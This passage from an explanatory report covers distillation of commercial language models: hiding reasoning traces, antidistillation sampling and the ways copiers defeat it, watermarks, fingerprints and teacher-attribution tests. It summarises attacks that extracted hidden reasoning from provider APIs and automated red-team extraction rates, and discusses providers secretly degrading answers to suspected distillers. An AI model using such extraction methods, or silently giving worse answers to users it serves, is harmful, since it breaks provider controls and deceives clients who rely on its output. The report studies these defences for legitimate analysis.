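The small surrogate provides better evidence of copying because it was much weaker than GPT-5 mini. Training on its own traces made the student worse, while training on traces rebuilt using GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries raised the student's score 2 points above its starting level on MATH500 and 3.3 points on JEEBench. So the student did gain something useful from the commercial model, though not much. With a Llama student, the rebuilt traces were no better than the small surrogate's own on MATH500, at 48.3 against 48.8 per cent.

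More questions might have helped the copier. With R1 as the surrogate, the Qwen student's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0 per cent with 5,000 questions to 80.8 per cent with 15,000. Zhang and colleagues also expect a copier to gain more when the large model is far ahead of every open model. The experiment did not cover that case, which is the one providers worry about most.

Withholding the summary as well seems to help the provider. When R1 stood in for the commercial model, the Qwen student trained on the small surrogate's rebuilt traces scored 71.8 per cent on MATH500 with summaries and 66.4 per cent without them. With a weak surrogate, the student without summaries finished below its starting score on MATH500 and only 1.4 points above it on JEEBench, although Zhang and colleagues write that hiding summaries does not prevent copying.

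### How both results can be true

OpenAI compared full traces with summaries, while the Cornell group mainly compared rebuilt traces with summaries. Both findings hold if rebuilt traces are better for training than summaries but worse than full traces. The Cornell group found that order in its own test on R1, where the Qwen student scored 63.0 per cent on MATH500 after training on answers and summaries, 71.8 per cent on rebuilt traces and 79.8 per cent on R1's real traces.

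OpenAI's student learned from the unmodified summaries, so the experiment measures what a copier gets from them with little effort. It does not show how much of the gap a copier could have closed by first reconstructing the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning may close more of the gap between students taught from summaries and those taught from full reasoning traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues objected that earlier tests of such defences stopped when distillation ended, although a serious copier would go on training. They had a weak model, not trained for the task, expand summaries into approximate traces, then taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama student from these. Immediately after distillation, this student did worse than one taught from full traces, but after reinforcement learning the two performed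 almost equally on the harder mathematics problems. The same was true when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

Simple arithmetic suggests why a rough trace can be enough for a student that is then trained with reinforcement learning. With DeepSeek's method, a student learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a success (1 − 0.999¹⁶). If training on rebuilt traces raises the student's success rate to 5 per cent, that chance becomes 56 per cent. If full traces would have raised the rate to 8 per cent, it becomes 74 per cent. Full traces help more, but most of the benefit comes from getting the student to succeed occasionally, after which reinforcement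 learning can raise its success rate further. Javaheri and colleagues saw this pattern in their students. Distillation widened the range of problems the students could solve in many attempts, and reinforcement learning made them more likely to succeed on the first.

OpenAI's scores are partly consistent with this. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries scored about a ninth as high as the other student before reinforcement learning and about four-fifths as high afterwards. On ExploitBench, however, the gap grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points.

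Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough to rebuild approximate reasoning. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, since they tested only mathematics and student models of at most 3 billion parameters. A summary of a mathematical solution may contain nearly every important step, while a summary of a security task lasting hundreds of thousands of tokens must leave out far more. OpenAI's later experiment included reinforcement learning, and students trained on full traces still did clearly better than those trained on summaries. But the experiment used little reinforcement learning, and a rival with a large budget would do much more. On present evidence, summaries probably protect long, complicated work better than short problems with checkable answers, and the protection weakens as the copier spends more on further training.

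### Why encryption was not enough

Encryption hides the traces only if nobody can get the provider's systems to reveal them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the August 2026 study that Schneier quotes, showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The encrypted text was not tied to the conversation that produced it, so the providers' systems also accepted it in other conversations. The July campaign that OpenAI linked to people at Moonshot relied on the same weakness.

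The flaw also exposed clients. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with a model, and few knew what the encrypted parts contained. The study decoded 315,320 pieces of reasoning from public collections and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, or roughly one sensitive item for every 570 pieces. Some of the hidden reasoning also contained dangerous information that the model had withheld when refusing a request.

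Google had closed the gap by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments. In October 2026, the security firm Xint reported a different flaw in OpenAI's API that also exposed raw reasoning (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). A provider that sends its model's reasoning to every client, even encrypted, has to get many details right.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

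OpenAI's fix, introduced with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, binds each piece of reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a client changes a message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it but keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI also stopped older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

Other defences target attempts to persuade the model to reveal its reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used attacks that had worked before to train the model to refuse such requests while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what clients send. Another checks what the model returns and the values it passes to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer.

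To test this, OpenAI had six AI models attack its own models. The attackers could see only what an outside client sees, and they changed their approach based on the replies. The table gives their average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

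These are large improvements. If each of the 16,000 requests in the July campaign's two-day burst had the attackers' average chance of success for earlier questions, 8,640 would succeed at the old rate and 32 at the new one. But real copiers try many approaches and reuse whichever works, so one method that the six attackers missed could matter more than their average success rate.

The comparison also changes both the model and its defences, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from binding the reasoning to its history. Binding does not block direct requests for the current reasoning, but their success rate also fell sharply, so training and classifiers must account for part of the change. The test covers only extraction, so its figures exclude copiers who rebuild reasoning from summaries and never ask for the hidden text.

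OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate for the new defences, so clients can't tell how often they block legitimate requests. A system that refused every question about how an answer came about would also score close to zero. Anthropic published a false-alarm rate for the similar classifier it introduced in October.

### What honest clients lose

Many clients edit a conversation's history for good reasons. They replace old messages with a short summary to save money, shorten long tool results, or change the settings partway through. Under the new rules, each of these edits discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to reason again, which adds cost and delay and can make the answer worse, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

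Clients that pair a small model with a large one may notice the loss of hidden reasoning more than others. The large model keeps its reasoning if the small model removes patients' names before a message is first sent, but loses it if the small model later shortens or cleans up earlier messages. The reasoning would also be lost if a router moved a conversation from a new model to an older, cheaper one.

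Clients also pay for reasoning they cannot read. The Cornell group paid $2 per million output tokens for GPT-5 mini. At that price, 3,200 tokens of reasoning on each of 10,000 questions cost about $64, more than nine-tenths of the group's $70 bill.

The more serious complaint concerns safety. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026), writing as a developer, says that clients need the reasoning to trace what an agent did. O'Shei admits that a model's written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so seeing it can let someone stop the agent before it does damage. A client can still see the summary and the agent's actions, but a summary one-fifth as long as the original may well omit the sentence that would have warned them, and actions reveal a bad plan only once the agent has begun to carry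 it out.

Providers answer the practical complaints more fully than the complaint about secrecy. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation's history without rewriting it, and offers a tool that shortens long conversations while preserving the reasoning that comes afterwards. It defends secrecy on public safety grounds, arguing that a copied model may lack the original's refusals. Hidden traces have also been found to contain passwords and dangerous details, which is a reason for caution unrelated to competitors. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that summaries stop distillation, but still think they are useful for keeping such information hidden.

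OpenAI's argument concerns traces in large quantities, but an audit seldom needs many. A client investigating one failed run needs the reasoning from that run, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distill R1. A provider could probably release a few full traces after an incident without making imitation much easier, as long as it knew who was asking, because a distiller with thousands of accounts could report thousands of incidents. Releasing traces afterwards would not address O'Shei's main concern, which is stopping an agent while it is still running.

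## Can answers be useful to read but poor to train on?

Researchers have found ways to alter a model's reasoning so that it usually still reaches the right answer but teaches a student model much less. The protection looked strong in early tests, in which the copier trained on every reasoning trace unchanged. Most of it disappears when the copier gives more weight to the useful traces or keeps training the student afterwards. US security agencies nevertheless advise providers to alter their answers to clients they suspect of distillation, so a wrongly suspected client could get worse answers without knowing it.

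### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that hides its model's reasoning also hides it from clients who want to check an agent's work. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) proposed leaving the reasoning visible and changing how the model picks its words. A model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a text, and the method makes it choose the ones that are worse for a student model to learn from more often.

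The provider cannot know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It also picks a task to protect, such as mathematics, and measures the stand-in's loss on that task. For each possible next token *x*, it estimates Δ(*x*), the amount by which this loss would rise if the stand-in took a small training step on *x*. It then samples the next token with a probability proportional to

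exp( ln *p*(*x*) / *T* + λΔ(*x*) )

Here *p*(*x*) is the large model's own probability for the token, *T* is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the protection. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling. A higher λ harms the student more but also makes the large model less accurate.

Calculating Δ directly would be hopelessly slow, because the provider would have to train and retest the stand-in for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small training step, the rise in loss depends on how well two directions in the stand-in's weights line up: the direction *g* that raises the task loss fastest, and the direction that makes *x* more probable. The result is the same whichever direction the provider moves in. So it can move the weights along *g* and see how the probability of *x* changes:

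Δ(*x*) ≈ [ ln *q*(*x*; θ + ε*g*) − ln *q*(*x*; θ − ε*g*) ] / 2ε

In this formula, *q* is the stand-in's probability, θ stands for its weights and ε is a small number, 0.01 in the experiments. The provider computes *g* once and keeps two copies of the stand-in, one slightly worse at the task and one slightly better. A token becomes more likely if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does.

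Suppose a text again begins "Take the tablets with". The worse copy gives "food", "water" and "milk" probabilities of 0.495, 0.303 and 0.202, and the better copy gives them 0.505, 0.297 and 0.198. Subtracting the better copy's log probabilities from the worse copy's and dividing by 0.02 gives a Δ of about −1 for "food" and +1 for the other two. If the large model's probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, then at a temperature of 1 and a λ of 0.5 they become about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. With a λ of 0.1, "food" would fall only to 0.66. Each change is small, but the changes can add up over the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a trace.

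### The first results

Savani and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen as the stand-in, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the student. The stand-in and the student came from different companies, as they probably would in practice.

On the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the method lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90 to 89 per cent and the student's from 65 to 56 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, the teacher normally scored 72 per cent and the student up to 52. When the method lowered the teacher's score by 4 per cent, the student's fell to as low as 40. Raising the temperature, a cruder way to make text less reliable, left the student at about 52 for the same drop in the teacher's score. The researchers compared Δ with random changes that had the same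 statistical properties, and concluded that Δ contains real information about what harms a student. They found similar trade-offs on the harder MATH problems.

During training, the student's loss on the altered traces kept falling while its loss on other problems rose. A copier who tracked only the loss on the traces would think training was going well, but could see the damage by testing the student on new questions.

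The method requires two extra calculations with the stand-in for every token. Savani and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the usual computation when the stand-in is half the teacher's size. In a later test, *The Distillation Game* found that generation took 2.9 times as long on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH. The method is also sensitive to the setting of λ. When the researchers switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter stand-in and kept the same λ, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21 per cent, and they had to roughly halve λ to restore it.

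### Altered traces that people can still read

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a person can follow the reasoning. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and endless repetition. In one trace reproduced in *The Distillation Game*, a model asked about empty seats on an aeroplane restated the question and wrote "raid" over and over. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language partway through an English question. It calls this "anti-distillation hacking" because the model reaches the right answer through reasoning that is hard to use.

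Later methods try to do less damage to the text. *The Distillation Game* proposes mixing the large model's probabilities *p* with the stand-in's probabilities *q*, in proportion to *p*^(1−γ) × *q*^γ. If the large model gives "food", "water" and "milk" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the stand-in gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then a γ of 0.65 produces mixed probabilities of about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The large model writes more like a small one, so a student has less to learn from it. Generation on GSM8K took 1.6 times as long as usual. A Claude model that graded how easily a reader could check each trace gave more high marks to traces from this method than to traces from antidistillation sampling.

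A provider can instead train the large model to be hard to imitate. DOGe, a 2025 method, retrains only the last layer so that the model's probabilities move away from those of a stand-in student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that the resulting traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words. The paper's own method aims to alter traces less noticeably, and students trained on them still did worse than students trained on unaltered traces.

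Rewriting a trace after the model has finished leaves the final answer unchanged. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) takes this approach and reports that it works against students of up to 32 billion parameters, far larger than those in most of these tests. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the traces, which still affected students' GSM8K scores after an automatic tool had paraphrased the text. However, the study calls such paraphrasing a "legacy" attack, and a copier today could use a much stronger language model to clean up the traces.

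The most dramatic result for rewriting comes from Ma and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that their rewritten traces cut a Llama student's score on GSM8K from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent, while the teacher's score rose slightly. *The Distillation Game* examined the training data they had released and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. The same Llama model had scored 3.4 per cent when trained on final answers alone, so most of the protection probably comes from removing the reasoning, which a provider could do more simply by hiding it.

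### When the copier adapts

Early tests assumed that the copier asked each question once, gave every trace equal weight in training and then stopped. In 2026, three groups showed how much the protection depended on those assumptions.

*The Distillation Game* dropped the assumption that a student weights all traces equally. Its adaptive student gives more weight to the traces that seem most useful for the task, without sending new queries or rewriting anything. The paper used the same models as the original experiments. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

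| Test | Protection | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Mixing with the stand-in | 82 | 39 | 49 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| MATH | Mixing with the stand-in | 60 | 9 | 13 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. The provider's own model also lost about 5 points of accuracy, which is a poor trade. The method still gave some protection, but the researchers regard the adaptive scores as a minimum because a real copier could do more than choose among traces it already had. Discarding visibly broken traces helped the student much less. In a separate run, it raised the ordinary student's score by 2.6 points, leaving it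 almost 16 points below the adaptive student's.

The study's mathematics helps explain why the protection is fragile. If the provider can measure which outputs are most useful to a student, its best response is to make those outputs rarer, and the copier's best response is to give them more weight. The provider can't remove them all if it wants to keep its model useful.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) varied what the copier could do in the same experiment. Simple cleanup of the collected text made even traces from stronger settings worth training on again. At the three weakest settings tested, a copier with twice as many queries recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. At stronger settings, the copier needed no more queries than an honest client, because a client who needs correct answers also has to ask again when the model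 gets one wrong. Access to one optional API feature removed almost all the protection at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

Javaheri and colleagues also tested antidistillation sampling, using a student with only half a billion parameters. They tried three strengths of the method, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings scored almost the same as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one that had never been distilled. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher very bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

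These tests used small models and mostly mathematics problems, whose answers a copier can easily check. Altered traces might be more effective for work such as legal drafting, where it's harder to tell a useful example from a harmful one, but none of the studies shows that. A provider that relied on these methods could also be less careful about other protections.

### Altering answers only for suspected distillers

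Altering every client's answers does the provider too much harm. If it alters only its answers to suspected distillers, other clients are unaffected, and it can alter those answers more heavily. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make copying less worthwhile. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies mean requests judged malicious with high confidence, and that the provider would not tell the user about the change.

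A provider that alters its answers has good reason to keep the alteration secret. When Anthropic banned the accounts Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to other accounts. A copier that doesn't know it has been caught keeps paying for poor data, and may not discover the problem until it has spent far more on training. A copier that only suspects alteration still has to check everything it buys, which makes copying slower and more expensive.

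But secrecy also makes mistakes more harmful. A client whose request is blocked knows it and can complain or use another model, while a client that gets a subtly worse answer has no reason to do either. Suppose a provider wrongly suspects a hospital that uses its model to sort 50,000 letters. If accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, as it did for the teacher on GSM8K, the model would missort about 2,500 more letters. The hospital would pay for those answers and might blame its own staff or software. Such cases might not be rare, because false alarms can outnumber distillers.

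The honest client may also be easier to fool than the copier. The agencies say that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A company collecting solutions to programming problems can run the programs and discard those that fail, while a hospital may be using the model because it has no quick way to check the letters. Another difficulty is that, in Javaheri and colleagues' test, reinforcement learning largely undid the mild alterations, which a copier is least likely to notice. The alteration that lasted ruined most of the teacher's answers, so any copier who checked them would have noticed.

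Secretly altering answers would also make a model's results harder to trust. If a provider mistook safety researchers for distillers and altered its answers to them, the researchers would publish wrong conclusions about the model everyone else was using. And once clients know that a provider sometimes makes answers worse on purpose, they can't be sure whether a strange mistake is an accident.

Some silent measures already affect ordinary clients. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that Anthropic's API could add descriptions of nonexistent tools to a user's session without telling the user. They classify this as a defence against distillation. It changes what the model reads rather than deliberately giving a wrong answer, but the user is equally unaware of it.

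The case against secretly worsening answers seems stronger, at least where someone might act on them. A provider that suspects a client of copying can refuse requests openly, lower the client's usage limits or ask who it is. It could also alter only the reasoning, not the final answer, or add a watermark, which helps to prove copying later but does not prevent it. If a provider makes answers worse, it should do so only for accounts linked to a known campaign by separate evidence, such as shared payment details. It should also record which answers it changed, so that it can warn the client if the suspicion proves wrong.

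## Can an owner prove that another model was trained on its outputs?

An owner can prove this with very little statistical doubt if it hid a pattern in its model's answers before anyone collected them. Otherwise, it has to argue from similarities between the two models, which can have innocent causes. In both cases, a test can show only what a model learned from. To show who collected the answers and how, the owner needs account records like those Anthropic relied on in February 2026, and a court would have further questions.

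Proving that a text came from a model is easier than proving that someone trained a second model on such text. An owner rarely sees a rival's training files, so it can usually only prompt the finished model, which writes new sentences, and look for patterns that it probably learned from the owner's model.

### A watermark in the text

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but the owner can test for. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the design that much later work builds on. Before the model picks each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and a secret key, then uses the generator to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, on a *green list*. It then adds a number, δ, to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. The green list changes with the previous token,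 so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout a text.

Suppose a model's next word after "Take the tablets with" is "food", "water" or "milk", with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and only "water" is green. With a δ of 2, the probabilities become about 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. But if a token that isn't green starts with a probability of 0.99, its probability stays at 0.93 or higher. The watermark is therefore strong where several words are plausible, and weak in computer code, quotations and set phrases.

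Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, its *z-score* is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number produced by chance. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.12. If the owner counts 80, *z* is 30/6.12, or about 4.9.

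Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a score that high would arise by chance about once in two million texts. An exact calculation gives about once in 450,000. This is still strong evidence, but the approximation can make a chance match look rarer than it is. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that *z*-scores produce more false positives than the theory predicts, and recommends choosing the green lists so that an exact test is valid.

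Kirchenbauer's group counted any score above 4 as a detection, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. In one test with half the vocabulary green, they detected 98.4 per cent of 200-token watermarked texts. The misses were mostly passages that the model had memorised from human writing. Repetition can cause false alarms. If a person writes "Barack Obama" twenty times, the detector scores the same pair of words twenty times, so it should count each pair only once.

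Light editing does little to weaken the watermark in a long text. In a strict version that allows only green tokens, replacing 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way would still leave a score of about 6.3. Removing the watermark generally requires changing at least a quarter of the tokens, which a second language model could easily do by rewriting the text.

### Traces that survive training

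In watermarked text, certain tokens follow others unusually often. A student model trained on that text learns some of these preferences, even without access to the watermark key. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect *radioactivity* and shows how to measure it.

The trace is too faint to find in a single answer, so an owner has to collect a great deal of text from the suspect model. Suppose 25.3 per cent of a student's tokens are green when chance would give 25 per cent. Over 200 tokens, the *z*-score is about 0.1, which is well within chance variation. Over 600,000 tokens, it is about 5.4, which chance would produce about once in 25 million tests.

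Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They made one version with a watermark and one without, then mixed the two so that 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the training data carried the watermark. They trained a Llama-1 model on each mixture, choosing Llama-1 because its original training data differed from Llama-2's.

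If the suspect model's weights are public, the owner can feed it watermarked text and check whether it favours green tokens at each step. Otherwise, the owner must collect the suspect model's answers, which took roughly 10,000 queries in this experiment. It also helps if the owner kept the answers it sold to the suspect. The table shows how much watermarked data each test needed and the resulting *p-value*, the probability of a result at least that strong if the model had not trained on watermarked text.

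| What the owner has | Suspect's weights available | Only the suspect's answers available |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the answers it sold | 1% of the data: *p* below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% of the data: *p* below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No such record | 5% of the data: *p* below 10⁻⁵ | At least 10% of the data: *p* below 10⁻⁵ |

Five per cent of this dataset is about 5,000 instructions with answers. Mixing answers from several teachers would not necessarily hide any one teacher's contribution, since four equal sources would each supply 25 per cent. The watermark did not noticeably lower the student's scores on standard tests, so a copier would have had little reason to suspect it.

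A small counting mistake can lead an owner to accuse an innocent company with apparent certainty. In the answers-only test, the owner's prompts are themselves watermarked, so a model that repeats phrases from them produces green tokens it was not trained to favor. Sander and colleagues found that counting each token sequence only once did not solve this, since a model that had never trained on watermarked text still got an average *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they also left out tokens that followed a pair of tokens already in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of an innocent model.

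Further training weakens the trace. In the test where 10 per cent of the data was watermarked and the owner had access to the weights but no record of sales, a second round of training on human writing moved the typical *p*-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is much weaker evidence, but it would still convince most statisticians. The owner also has to test the student on text roughly similar to the watermarked training data. After training on watermarked English text, the student gave a *p*-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ on English prompts, but about 0.008 in the weakest of the other languages tested.

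Later studies found the same effect with other kinds of watermark and student. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), the *z*-score fell from about 20 in the teacher's text to about 6 in the trained model's text, but stayed above the threshold of 4. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) put the watermark in the teacher's weights, so that it would survive theft of the model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on 40,000 of the teacher's texts. The detector flagged 79 to 81 per cent of the student's texts, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 per cent for students of an unmarked teacher. The rate for the unmarked teacher's students exceeded the false-positive target of 1 per cent, so the study advises owners to include such students when they set the threshold.

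With a valid result from this kind of watermark test, an owner could say that the suspect model learned from text carrying the owner's watermark, and state the odds of a chance match. The result would not prove that the suspect model's owner had bought the answers, since someone else might have published them.

### Planted fingerprints

An owner can also train its model to behave in an unusual way that it can test for later, called a *fingerprint*. Many fingerprints are secret pairs of a question no customer would think to ask and a reply only the owner's model would give. A fingerprint can expose someone who stole the weights, but it is much less useful against distillation, because a copier that asks ordinary questions never collects the secret reply. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) explains that such hidden responses can therefore be lost in the student.

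*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) shows that detecting whether a model was trained on another's outputs can depend on the type of fingerprint used. After a Llama-2 student was trained on a Mistral model's ordinary answers, its score on the study's own fingerprint test rose from 0.31 to 0.88, but its scores on three competing tests did not rise.

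A fingerprint is more likely to pass to a student model if it appears in ordinary answers. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to structure their concluding sentences in certain ways when answering questions in one field, such as mathematics or medicine. The pattern is in how the parts of the sentence relate in meaning, so it can survive rewording. To test a suspected model, the owner asks it 100 new questions in that field and counts the concluding sentences that fit the pattern.

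Sun and colleagues estimated that an unmarked model's conclusions fit by accident at most 2.95 per cent of the time. For a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 1,000, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) × ln 1000) = 2.95 + 18.58

which they rounded up to 22. A suspect therefore needs at least 23 matching conclusions. All 57 combinations of model and test condition passed, and no unmarked model did. The 57 came from only a few models, so they are weaker evidence than 57 separate models would be. A distilled student also passed when only 5 per cent of its training data came from the marked field.

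*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) combines the green-list watermark with antidistillation sampling, which uses a small stand-in model to predict what a student will learn. An ordinary watermark raises every green logit equally, but this method gives the biggest boost to green tokens to which the stand-in already assigns high probability, on the theory that a student will pick these up more easily. If the stand-in gives "food", "water" and "milk" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only "water" is green, the method raises the logit for "water" in proportion to 0.21 and lowers those for "food" and "milk" in proportion to 0.15 and 0.06.

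The researchers tested 100 student models trained on fingerprinted answers and 100 trained on plain ones. In the most realistic version of the test, the owner had no record of the training data, saw only the student's text and had guessed wrongly about which model the copier would train. The method identified 55 per cent of the fingerprinted students without flagging any of those trained on plain answers, while an ordinary watermark identified 24 per cent. Zero false positives among 100 students is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent.

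The fingerprint made the teacher much less accurate. At this setting the teacher solved only 67 per cent of the school arithmetic problems, whereas Savani and colleagues had measured about 90 per cent for the unaltered model under somewhat different conditions. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) argues that a usable mark has to appear reliably in students and almost never in other models, while leaving both teacher and student about as accurate as before. By that standard, this fingerprint was too damaging to put in every customer's answers. Xu and colleagues suggest using it only on requests that look like distillation, but the fingerprint gets weaker in the student as the copier mixes in unmarked answers.

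A match with a planted fingerprint supports much the same claim as a watermark match. But either stolen weights or distillation can produce a fingerprint match, so the owner may know that the suspect model derives from its own without knowing how.

### Comparing models that carry no mark

An owner that planted nothing can still compare the suspect's writing with that of several possible teachers. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, their method, DistillDetect, measures how much better the suspect predicts that teacher's answers than the earlier version does.

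Suppose the older version's average loss is 1.40 nats per token on teacher A's answers and 0.90 on teacher B's, and the newer version's losses are 1.10 and 0.80. The newer version still predicts B's answers better, but its loss fell by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.10 on B's, which suggests that A was the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues' method picked out the true teacher for all 19 of their students when they knew it was among four candidates. It also identified DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher of seven publicly released models. But a real investigator doesn't know that the right teacher is on the list. When "none of these" was a possible result, the method detected 13 of the 19 students. The researchers also tested it with the true teacher removed from the list. It never wrongly identified another model as the teacher when they had set its threshold using other students of the same teacher,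 but it did so in 5 of 19 cases when they had set the threshold without any students of that teacher.

The method requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which most commercial APIs withhold, and a suitable earlier version of that model. It also works best when the investigator can see the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method never identified R1. A provider that hides its model's reasoning to prevent distillation may therefore make distillation harder for outsiders to detect.

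*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that requires only the models' text. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five, such as article, adjective, noun. It then checks whether the suspect model's patterns are closer to one teacher's than the usual resemblance between models would explain. The table shows the paper's results for two groups of 19 students. "False" means that a method named another model as the teacher after the researchers had removed the true teacher from the list.

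| Method | Mathematics: found | Mathematics: false | Conversation: found | Conversation: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Asking another language model (Solar Pro 4) | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

DistillDetect did worse here than in its developers' own tests, so its error rates seem to depend heavily on the setup. SCOUT made no false accusations in 19 cases, but its actual rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 15 per cent, which is far too high for a SCOUT result to support an accusation on its own.

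Jang and colleagues also tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other developers had built by further training R1's distilled students, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT identified R1 as the original teacher of all 12. But in other experiments, further training on new examples made an earlier teacher impossible to identify, and accuracy fell sharply when the list of possible teachers included close relatives of the real one. Jang and colleagues write that SCOUT's results should not count as conclusive evidence, and that failing to detect copying does not rule it out.

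Tests like these could support an owner's claim that the suspect model resembles its own more than any other model tested. The owner should also name the models it tested, because the true teacher may not have been among them.

### Models that give another company's name

Chatbots name the wrong company as their developer too often for the mistake to be good evidence of copying, though it often makes people suspect it. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. OpenAI was the most common wrong answer, and the models that gave it included one from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

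*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, reports in one place that 36 of them misnamed themselves and in another that 38 did. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 called itself Claude, which fits Anthropic's accusation against the company. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, once called itself ChatGPT and another time said DeepSeek had developed it, so misnaming alone does not prove that a model was trained on another's outputs.

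A model can learn the wrong name for itself from ordinary training data, which contains many chatbot conversations and articles about chatbots. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related problem, in which models refer users to another company's services because general datasets mention those services so often. If a developer does not teach its model a name, the model may give the name of the best-known assistant.

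Such a statement proves little. Suppose 20 of 100 models were trained on a company's answers, and 12 of those 20 give that company's name. If 16 of the other 80 also give it, then 16 of the 28 models giving the name were not trained on the company's answers. Nobody can calculate the true error rate from these surveys, because they did not establish which models had learned from which. An owner could reasonably investigate a model that gives the wrong name, but the name alone does not prove that the model was trained on the owner's outputs.

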